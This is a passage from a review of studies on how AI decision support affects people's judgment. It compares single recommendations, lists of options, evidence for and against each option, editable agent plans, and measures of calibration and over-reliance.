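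Physicians did not adjust to the other kinds of advice in the same selective way. Those who saw options to consider chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without the AI, and the rise did not depend significantly on whether the options were good. Listing options to avoid made little difference when the warnings were right, because physicians rarely chose those treatments anyway. But when the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

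### Did the options take attention from the patient?

Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation was so quick to read that physicians could spend their effort on the patient. If it conflicted with their own plan, they had a reason to look at the case again. With several conflicting options, physicians may instead have spent that effort working out why the AI had suggested them.

The evidence for this is what the physicians reported. Those who saw one recommendation were more likely to say the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. In written comments, seven physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. Six described confusion or discomfort at conflicting suggestions, and five of those had seen options to consider.

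These numbers are small, and physicians may not know what held their attention. They also rated the three displays about equally usable, although a list that distracted them might have scored lower. Recording how long they spent on the patient's details and how long on the advice would be a better test.

### Showing the analyses an agent did not choose

More options gave a clearer benefit in an experiment on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a person's behalf. An agent often has to fill in details that its user left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the price for residents. The teacher checks the agent's steps, sees nothing wrong and has to pay a surcharge at the door.

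A path map shows the choices the agent could have made and where each would have led. The researchers tested one with 48 people who knew some statistics, using two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive.

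Every participant answered one question after seeing a single analysis and the other after seeing several. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. The larger display showed either all nine or just the lowest, middle and highest. Participants estimated the answer before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (extreme result − first estimate)

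If someone first guesses 2, sees a result of 10 and changes their estimate to 8, they gave the result a weight of 6/8 = 0.75. Showing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average, which would bring this person's final estimate down to about 5.8.

People also spent over two minutes longer on the larger display and found it more demanding. Nine analyses may have reduced the weight slightly more than three did, but the difference was too uncertain to tell. So three may be enough if they cover the range of results.

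Neither question had an agreed right answer, so over-reliance here means giving too much weight to an extreme result. The researchers made the single analysis as misleading as they could. If an agent chose an analysis near the middle, people would have less to correct after seeing the others. The experiment shows that alternatives can protect people from an unlucky choice by the agent, but it doesn't show how often people need that protection.

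### When people miss the flaw anyway

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analyses of a television company's sales. They hid the code and described each analysis in plain language. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and they offered a bonus to those who did best.

The ten people in the first survey still missed serious problems. Most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays. In another task, the AI looked for the best level of advertising only within the range the company had tried before. Nobody objected, although spending more is an obvious idea for a marketer.

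In a second survey, 18 people saw the analyses set out in clear steps. For half of the tasks, they also saw two alternatives to each step. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original text, compared with eight of nine who saw the steps alone and only four of nine who also saw the alternatives.

People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks. Those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives, so the extra text may simply have made people think harder. On three other tasks, they found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps. All of these differences are uncertain because only nine people did each version of each task.

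### Task, expertise or type of option

Expertise probably explains part of the contrast with sepsis. Most of the physicians considered themselves experts in treating it, so they could see how to improve a recommendation. Few of the people using the path map could do this. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, so the display gave most of them options they lacked. But the business professionals also lacked technical expertise, and alternatives did not consistently help them.

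The type of option seems to matter more there. The path map showed the result of every analysis, so anyone could see that nine results disagreed. The business professionals read descriptions of other methods, such as a different way to measure a model's error, but didn't see what those methods would have found, so they had to work out for themselves whether the difference in method mattered.

The task also matters. A person estimating a number can respond to conflicting results by moving towards the middle, but a doctor shown both fluids and diuretics cannot compromise between them, because one adds fluid and the other removes it. The researchers also measured success differently, using expert ratings for sepsis, movement towards extreme results for the path map, and the number of flaws found for the business analyses. None of the experiments varied task, expertise and type of option separately,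 so their relative importance is unknown.

### Editing an agent's plan

Another approach is to show one plan and let people rewrite it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and carried out each step in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent took it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

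Editing helped with one flawed plan. A user wanted to make two currency transactions, but the agent had put both into one step and could perform only one action per step. The task never succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan. Those who could edit had a button for splitting a step, yet only 10–13% got both transactions done.

Editing made the plan worse on the three tasks where it was already correct. The researchers' scores for these plans, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded for 89–95% of people who could not edit the plan and 75–82% of those who could.

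Correcting actions as they happened was more useful when the agent had a sound plan but carried it out badly. For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not significant.

Editing also didn't help people judge whether they should trust a plan. On the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group judged this correctly, mostly because people trusted plans that looked plausible. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does for programmers, but it made the work more demanding instead.

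The sepsis physicians improved poor advice by changing it, while many of these users made good plans worse. The physicians were working within their own field, whereas the users had to learn what the agent could do and how to write steps it would interpret correctly. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. With a better agent, more of the plans would already be good, so users would have fewer to fix and more that their edits could damage.

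### Searching for a good answer together

Sometimes the person and the AI start with no options and have to find them. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), Gurney, Miller and Pynadath gave people two on-screen dials with 24 positions each. Each of the 576 combinations had a hidden score. Participants tried combinations, saw how each one scored and stopped when satisfied. The effect of one dial depended on the position of the other, much as the best size of house depends on whether the buyer can work from home.

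The 397 people in the analysis did two searches alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. They tried an average of 43 combinations across the first two searches and 30 across the last two. Their final scores were about 3% lower with the helper. They explored new regions about as often as before but did less fine-tuning around the good combinations they had found, perhaps because they expected the helper to do it.

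The drop came mainly from people whose scores appeared as losses to reduce. They tried 20 fewer combinations with the helper and ended with worse results. People whose scores appeared as gains tried only six fewer and did about as well as they had alone.

Everyone worked alone first, so tiredness could account for some of the decline. But the number of combinations fell significantly only when people began working with the helper, which suggests that they were relying on it. They had also given up control of one dial, which may have made fine-tuning harder even for those who wanted to continue. The helper was deliberately simple and sometimes accepted a worse setting to explore. Participants did not know how it worked, so they could not tell which parts of the search they still needed to do themselves.

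## Showing evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Hypothesis-driven support shows the evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster. But Miller thinks most AI decision support resembles Bluster.

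### Judging the problem and judging the AI

A doctor who sees an AI label a mark "malignant" has to decide both what the mark is and whether to believe the AI. Miller argues that explaining the recommendation helps mainly with deciding whether to believe it, although the doctor has to make a diagnosis anyway. Evidence about the mark itself helps directly with the diagnosis.

She still has to judge the AI to some extent, because its evidence can be wrong. If it counts purple ink as a sign of cancer, she has to notice, but recognizing ink is much easier than judging whether the model is reliable.

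Miller also objects that the usual explanations are one-sided, since they give reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

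His prototype for skin lesions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding are evidence for it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour are evidence against it.

### Putting a number on evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, measure each feature by its weight of evidence. For two hypotheses, this is the logarithm of a ratio:

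weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if it is melanoma / chance of the feature if it is keratosis)

A positive weight favours melanoma and a negative one favours keratosis. Some invented figures for a mark that must be one or the other:

| Feature | Share of melanomas with it | Share of keratoses with it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black colour | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Sharp border | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

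The total is +0.41, so the evidence favours melanoma. To get a probability, we also need to know how common melanoma was to begin with:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + weight of evidence

If one in five such marks is a melanoma, the odds are 1 to 4 and the log-odds are −1.39. Adding 0.41 from the evidence gives −0.98, which is a 27% probability of melanoma, so keratosis is still more likely. Someone who ignored the starting odds would put the probability of melanoma at 60%.

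People often make this mistake, even in their own field. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that showing the starting probabilities and the evidence separately should help, because a single final probability combines them. But when they interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who had used their tool, some struggled with the starting probabilities, and a busy doctor may well struggle with them too.

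Adding up the weights can also count much the same observation twice, for example if a system lists "black" and "very dark" as separate features. The full formula avoids this by calculating each weight given the features already counted, but simpler versions assume the features are independent.

The doctor can adjust the total using what she knows. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) suggest multiplying each weight by how important the decision-maker considers that piece of evidence. If the doctor knows the purple is ink, she gives it an importance of zero. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that combines weights of evidence with concepts, and demonstrates it on skin cancer images.

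Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of such approaches in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, and argue that weights of evidence are too simple for some decisions. They propose a network of arguments instead, in which a high fever might support a diagnosis of pneumonia, the diagnosis might support a treatment, and a doctor could dispute any link. Their system would then rank the treatments, which would bring back some of the influence of a recommendation. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea with users.

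### Tests against a single recommendation

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against each price, also without the answer. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

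| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for every price had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people were of an answer and whether it was right. They also took no longer than the others. People who saw evidence for a hidden answer often ignored the evidence because they could not tell which answer it supported.

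The evidence display was favoured because the AI was wrong half the time. Compared with the recommendation, it cut agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points but raised disagreement with right answers by 6.6 points. If those rates stayed the same, the recommendation would produce more correct decisions if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. People might treat a more accurate AI differently, but developers should not assume that the result applies to an AI that is usually right.

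*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose the law each post broke. Some had no AI help, some saw one suggested law with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw the arguments chose the right law, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped more when the AI favoured a law close to the right one than when it favoured an irrelevant law, since people more often spotted the irrelevant law anyway.

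The suggestion would do better overall only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. The median decision took 236 seconds with arguments and 204 with a suggestion. People who had read the arguments did not write better reasons for their reports, although they had just seen examples.

Evidence can also mislead people. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In a second experiment, where people explained their choices, everyone in the evidence group chose medium, but the right answer was high.

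### How much evidence people require

Two doctors can be about equally accurate but differ in how much evidence they need before they call a mark melanoma. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell melanomas from harmless marks. It uses the hit rate H, the share of melanomas a doctor calls melanoma, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless marks she calls melanoma:

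sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the doctor is better at telling the two kinds of mark apart. A positive c means she needs strong evidence before she says "melanoma", and a negative c means she needs less.

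Suppose a doctor sees 100 melanomas and 100 harmless marks, first without a recommendation and then with one:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.34 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 160 | 157 |

Her accuracy has hardly changed. She is no better or worse at telling the marks apart, but she now misses fewer cancers and orders more unnecessary biopsies. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this change.

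*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* looked for such a shift among 290 people in the UK. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and people judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and 70% of them were right. One group had no AI, and the others each had one of four kinds of help:

| Kind of help | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
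|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration of alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation required less evidence before saying a theme was present. This shift remained when people could explore alternatives, and it was largest in the group that also saw an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but required the same amount of evidence as everyone else. They were still members of the public, so this does not show how professionals would respond.

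The result for hypothesis-driven support is uncertain. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the change found with a plain recommendation. Hypothesis-driven support was also the slowest design, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

### When a lower threshold is right

In the skin example, the lower threshold finds eight more melanomas but also produces 11 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a melanoma is more than 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and most doctors would surely say it is.

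The answer changes when melanoma is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 marks are melanomas, the same shift finds four more cancers and leads to about 105 more biopsies. For the shift to be worthwhile, a missed melanoma would then have to be about 26 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In a criminal investigation, where a false alarm can mean accusing an innocent person, a lower threshold is harder to justify.

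Without AI, the people in the puzzle study were very cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. If we assume a sensitivity of 1, someone with that criterion would find about 25 of every 100 themes and raise about five false alarms in 100 puzzles without one. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37 and nine. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that is an improvement, so not every shift away from unaided judgment is harmful.

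The better objection is that the biopsy threshold changed by accident, because someone redesigned the screen. A clinic that wants to catch more melanomas can decide at what probability doctors should order a biopsy, and tell them.

### Decisions against the clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied emergency care for badly injured children. They gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 simulated cases based on real ones. A voice read out the findings for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed blood, neurosurgery or other urgent treatment. The researchers analyzed the 816 decisions about blood and neurosurgery.

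In some cases, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In others, it also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as without AI. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The two AI displays did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so the study shows that the combination helped, but not that the recommendation made the difference. Neither display slowed people down.

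The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, people answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers chosen while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due and 55% of the time when none was, although the displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap exists because the 64% figure excludes people who chose a wrong answer and later corrected it, but some of it may be luck.

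People changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing a wrong one. Most had already formed a view, so they could use the recommendation as a check. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation "forces me to stop and think." Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, and some worried about the legal consequences of overruling them.

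The display mainly summarised the patient's condition instead of setting out the case for and against each treatment, so this was not a full test of Miller's proposal. Clinicians had fewer concerns about the summary than about the recommendations, and one called it "pretty objective". But a summary can influence people through what it highlights or leaves out, and they may be less alert to that than to an explicit recommendation.

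### Responding to a person's own reasoning

An AI can also wait for the person to explain a plan and then comment on it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ExtendAI, a tool that does this for people choosing investment funds. The user writes which funds to buy or sell and why. A language model returns the same text with its comments inserted in bold, pointing out, for example, that two chosen funds overlap.

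Twenty-one people, most of them experienced in buying such funds, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious investor. Each worked once with ExtendAI and once with RecommendAI, which simply suggested trades. The sample was small and the researchers reported no significance tests, so the differences are only suggestive.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 min | 8.6 min |
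| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

People spread their investments slightly better across countries with ExtendAI and slightly better across industries with RecommendAI. They were surer of their decisions with RecommendAI but less happy with the results, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

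With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades people made were not in their original plan. They said it helped them find gaps in their reasoning, but some complained that it offered little new. Those who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to gain least. One admitted, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy."

Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some wanted concrete suggestions they could act on, while others felt these suggestions excluded them from the decision. The near-unanimous vote for Prudence at Miller's talk may therefore be weak evidence of what people want once they have to do the extra work.

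### The case for a recommendation

Miller accepts that evidence takes more effort to use, and that people may ignore it just as they ignore explanations. He recommends showing evidence for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. Recommendations may be better when the stakes are low, time is short or an organisation has to make many decisions. An extra 20 seconds hardly matters when a doctor is deciding on a biopsy, but an extra 20 seconds per post would add more than five hours to checking 1,000 social media posts.

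A recommendation may also be better for people who cannot weigh the evidence. A novice who does not know whether a sharp border matters can only add up the pluses and minuses for each diagnosis. If all the diagnoses were equally likely initially, the AI would have recommended the one with the highest total. The novice does more work to reach the same answer and may make a mistake in the addition.

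Experts can benefit from a recommendation as well, as the sepsis physicians did when they adapted a single suggested treatment.

The two approaches can be combined, but the order probably matters. In the puzzle study, people who could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation still lowered their threshold. The trauma display showed its recommendation only after most people had formed a view. This may be safer, but nobody has measured whether it keeps the threshold steady. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments on both sides only when the AI's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. That would save time on easy cases, but it relies on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. If the AI made a mistake with high confidence, the doctor would still be shown a plain recommendation.

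## Finding and reducing overconfidence

People who use an AI tool can overrate their own decisions, the model, or how much the tool helps them. These errors can occur separately, although studies often treat them as one. For example, a doctor might overrate the model while doubting her own diagnoses, or the reverse.

### Three errors and three measurements

Suppose our doctor classifies 100 skin images with an AI's help. These invented figures show each error separately:

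| What she judges | Her view | The truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own decisions | 85% sure on average | 70% right | 15 points of overconfidence |
| The model | Right 80% of the time | Right 75% of the time | 5 points too much trust |
| The tool's help | 12 extra right answers | 2 extra right answers | Benefit overstated by 10 answers |

To measure a doctor's overconfidence, researchers ask how sure she is of each decision, then subtract the share she got right from her average confidence. To measure her trust in the model, they can ask her to estimate its accuracy. To check how much she thinks the tool helps, they ask how many images she would have classified correctly without it, then compare her estimate with how she or similar doctors did on images classified without the tool.

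The tool may not have caused her 15 points of overconfidence. With it, she is 85% sure on average and gets 70% right. Working alone, she gets 68% right. If she was already 83% sure when working alone, the tool raised her confidence and her accuracy by two points each and left her overconfidence unchanged. If she was only 72% sure, the tool raised her confidence by 13 points but her accuracy by only two. A rise in confidence is a problem only when it exceeds the rise in accuracy. A doctor who goes from 70% sure and 70% right to 80% sure and 80% right has good reason to feel surer.

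*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust, which is what people say about a model, from reliance, which is what they do with its advice. It notes that people who report more trust do not necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately.

Reliance figures depend heavily on how researchers count. Suppose the AI is wrong on 25 of the doctor's 100 images. She initially got 15 of those 25 right and ten wrong, but after seeing the AI's answers she changes six of her right answers to wrong ones. Ma and colleagues would count every wrong final decision that follows wrong advice, so they would put her over-reliance at 16 out of 25, or 64%. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) would count only the six right answers she gave up, as a share of all 100 images, which gives 6%. The lower figure measures the harm the advice did, while the higher one also includes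 ten mistakes she would have made anyway.

### When the average looks fine

A doctor can have no overconfidence on average and still be wrong about which of her decisions to trust. Suppose she is 90% sure of her diagnoses for half of the images, but only 70% of them are right. For the other half, she is 60% sure and 80% are right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, but she is overconfident by 20 points on the first half, which she would be least likely to check.

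The expected calibration error finds this problem. Researchers sort decisions into bands by confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of decisions in the band × gap between accuracy and average confidence in the band)

Every gap counts as positive, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. Here the result is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. The result does not show whether she is overconfident or underconfident, so it is best to report the simple difference too.

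Measuring one person's calibration also requires many decisions. Li and colleagues sorted each person's 40 decisions per stage into four confidence bands. With ten decisions in each band, even a perfectly calibrated person would typically show a calibration error of about ten points by chance. This chance error matters less when comparing large groups than when telling one doctor that she is badly calibrated.

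### Useful tools that did not improve accuracy

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people decide better when they can change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changes. This only shows what the AI would have predicted for a different case and, unlike an intervention, does not correct anything the AI misread.

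The experiment had three tasks, with 1,296 people recruited online for each. In the first, they predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both predictions, they saw seven facts about the defendant, including age, race and criminal history. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

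Everyone practised and then judged 20 cases. The researchers divided people into six groups of 216, which had different help during practice and during the test. Some had no AI. Some saw the AI's prediction with the important facts highlighted. Others also had what-if tools, which let them move a slider for the defendant's age, for example, or delete a word from a biography. These tools also listed the weight the model gave to each fact or word.

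Half of the test cases resembled the AI's training data. The other half differed from it in the defendant's age or the length of the biography, so the AI was less reliable on them.

| | Pretrial release | Reoffending | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, familiar cases | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| AI alone, familiar cases | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| People alone, unfamiliar cases | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
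| AI alone, unfamiliar cases | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| Did what-if tools make the help seem more useful? | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did what-if tools improve accuracy? | No | No | No |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in every task. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people with AI help still did not reliably beat the AI. Compared with highlights alone, the what-if tools did not significantly raise accuracy or stop people from agreeing with wrong predictions. People with these tools also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with seven for the others.

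In both tasks about defendants, people who had the tools while deciding nevertheless rated the AI's help as more useful. They seem to have overestimated how much the tools helped, but it is unknown by how much, because they rated usefulness on a scale and did not estimate how many more cases they got right. A tool can also be useful for understanding a model without improving decisions. The ratings don't show whether people were too sure of their own predictions. There is also no good evidence that the tools made people trust the model too much, since the tools did not significantly change how often people agreed with its wrong predictions.

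After the tasks about defendants, participants named the three facts that had influenced them most. For pretrial release, those who had used what-if tools were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, although prior convictions were among the three best predictors. For reoffending, they were more likely to name race and sex, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. Race was one of the best predictors in that dataset, so people may partly have been learning what the data contained. This is still a concern, because it could lead them to judge defendants by race. Liu and colleagues say the evidence that the tools reinforce bias is preliminary.

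They also suspected that people with the tools made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. People who kept the tools during the test were wrong more often in these cases than people who had used them only in practice. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence about why the tools failed to help.

A pilot study with 15 people suggests a simpler reason, that people did not know what to do with the tools. Some hardly used them, while others experimented with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video and reminders for the main experiment, but a person who sees that a younger defendant would get a different prediction still has to work out what that means for the defendant they are assessing.

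### A little control and a lot more use

Being able to change the AI's output has a stronger effect on whether people use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied why people avoid forecasting models once they know the models make mistakes. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

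Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control they needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
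| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People allowed to adjust the model's output by up to two percentiles changed it by only 1.33 on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not much. In both experiments, those who could adjust the model made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used it. The extra use helped because people had been relying on the model too little.

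In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more likely to believe that it forecast better than they did. Everyone had used the same model, so the difference came from being able to adjust it. Such control can raise trust in a model regardless of its accuracy, which would cause over-reliance on a poor one.

Gomez and colleagues came close to showing this with their bird-identification task. Their 28 participants could name fewer than one bird in five on average, and the AI was right only 63% of the time. In one version, people asked the AI for a species. In the other two versions, they first described at least three of the bird's features, either choosing the features themselves or following the AI's suggestions. The AI appeared to use these descriptions, but the researchers had fixed its answers in advance.

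People accepted 34% of the AI's answers when they simply asked for them, 50% when they chose which of the bird's features to describe, and 48% when the AI suggested the features. After describing a bird, they accepted about half of the wrong answers and about half of the right ones, so their agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. They also decided about two seconds faster and felt more like part of a team. The increase in over-reliance was statistically significant when the AI suggested features (p = 0.038) but not quite when people chose their own (p = 0.056).

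### Why correcting a system can lower trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found the opposite effect. They showed people a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some people only said whether the system was right, while others also corrected the boxes. Those who corrected boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, in line with the researchers' earlier experiment, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). It made no significant difference whether people believed the system was learning from the corrections.

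In two further experiments, the system identified the topic of a text and people corrected its list of the most relevant words. This time, correcting the system did not lower trust. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the task is. Moving a misplaced box fixes a clear error, but the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so people who change it may feel that they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking.

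That cannot fully explain the forecasting results. A student's rank on a test is as objective as the position of a box, yet people thought more highly of the forecasting model when they could adjust it. Whether people can see the mistakes may matter more, with control raising trust when mistakes are hidden and lowering it when they are obvious. Someone who corrects a box has just looked closely at an error, but someone who adjusts a forecast doesn't yet know whether it was wrong. Similarly, a novice who describes a bird can't tell whether the AI named the right species.

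The experiments also differed in what the person had at stake. Adjusting a forecast changed a person's own result and bonus, while correcting a box was work done for the system. None of the experiments separately varied how visible mistakes were, how subjective the task was and what the person had at stake, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

When a doctor corrects a model's concepts, the effect on her trust may depend on which concepts she corrects. If she switches off "purple" on several ink-marked lesions, she might underrate a model that identifies everything else well. If she adjusts concepts that she cannot judge, she might overrate it. Her impression of whether the model is getting better or worse would be no more reliable. People in the box experiment thought the system was getting worse, and people in the text experiments thought it was improving, but its accuracy didn't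 change in either.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

An AI that displays its confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. They always gave their own answer and confidence first. The AI was right 80% of the time and 80.4% confident on average. The participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

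While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's. When they went back to working alone, their confidence moved partway back but was still closer to the AI's than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it while they watched.

The AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but most participants were less accurate than the AI. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and 72% sure. If working with the AI makes her 78% sure of her own answers but no more accurate, her overconfidence grows from eight points to 14. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and those whose confidence was closest to the AI's tended to be the worst calibrated. Among the 25 who were more confident than the AI, those closer to its confidence level tended to be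 better calibrated.

Matching the AI's confidence makes sense when a person adopts its answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always follows it should be about 80% sure. When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence was about eight points from the AI's for their initial answers and within three points for their final decisions. The mistake is to become surer of answers that the AI did not help to produce.

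Li and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. Accuracy did not improve over the three stages, but practice can make people more comfortable with a task without making them better at it.

Participants in this experiment could not change the AI's answer. The drift might be worse in an interactive tool, where the number that makes a doctor more confident may result from her own correction.

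Overconfidence does not always lead to over-reliance. Among people who received AI advice, those with worse calibration gave up fewer right answers for wrong advice but more often rejected advice that would have corrected them. Most of them were overconfident, which gave them less reason to listen. Reducing their confidence could therefore help them accept good advice but also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

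### Recording a judgment first

The easiest remedy is to have people record their answer and how sure they are of it before they see the AI's answer. The record shows what the AI changed and prevents people from later believing they had agreed with it all along. But participants in the study by Li and colleagues did this, and their confidence still drifted. By the second case with the AI, they had seen how confident it was on the first. Recording a judgment first can protect it from the AI's answer to the current case, but not from the influence of earlier cases.

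Making an independent judgment first can also lead people to use a good model less. In the first forecasting experiment, one group saw each of the model's forecasts before making their own and could depart from it as much as they liked. Their forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. The group that saw the forecasts also made smaller errors than the group that had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Anchoring on the model helped because its forecasts were usually more accurate than theirs. An independent first judgment is more valuable when the person has information the model lacks.

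### Practice with feedback

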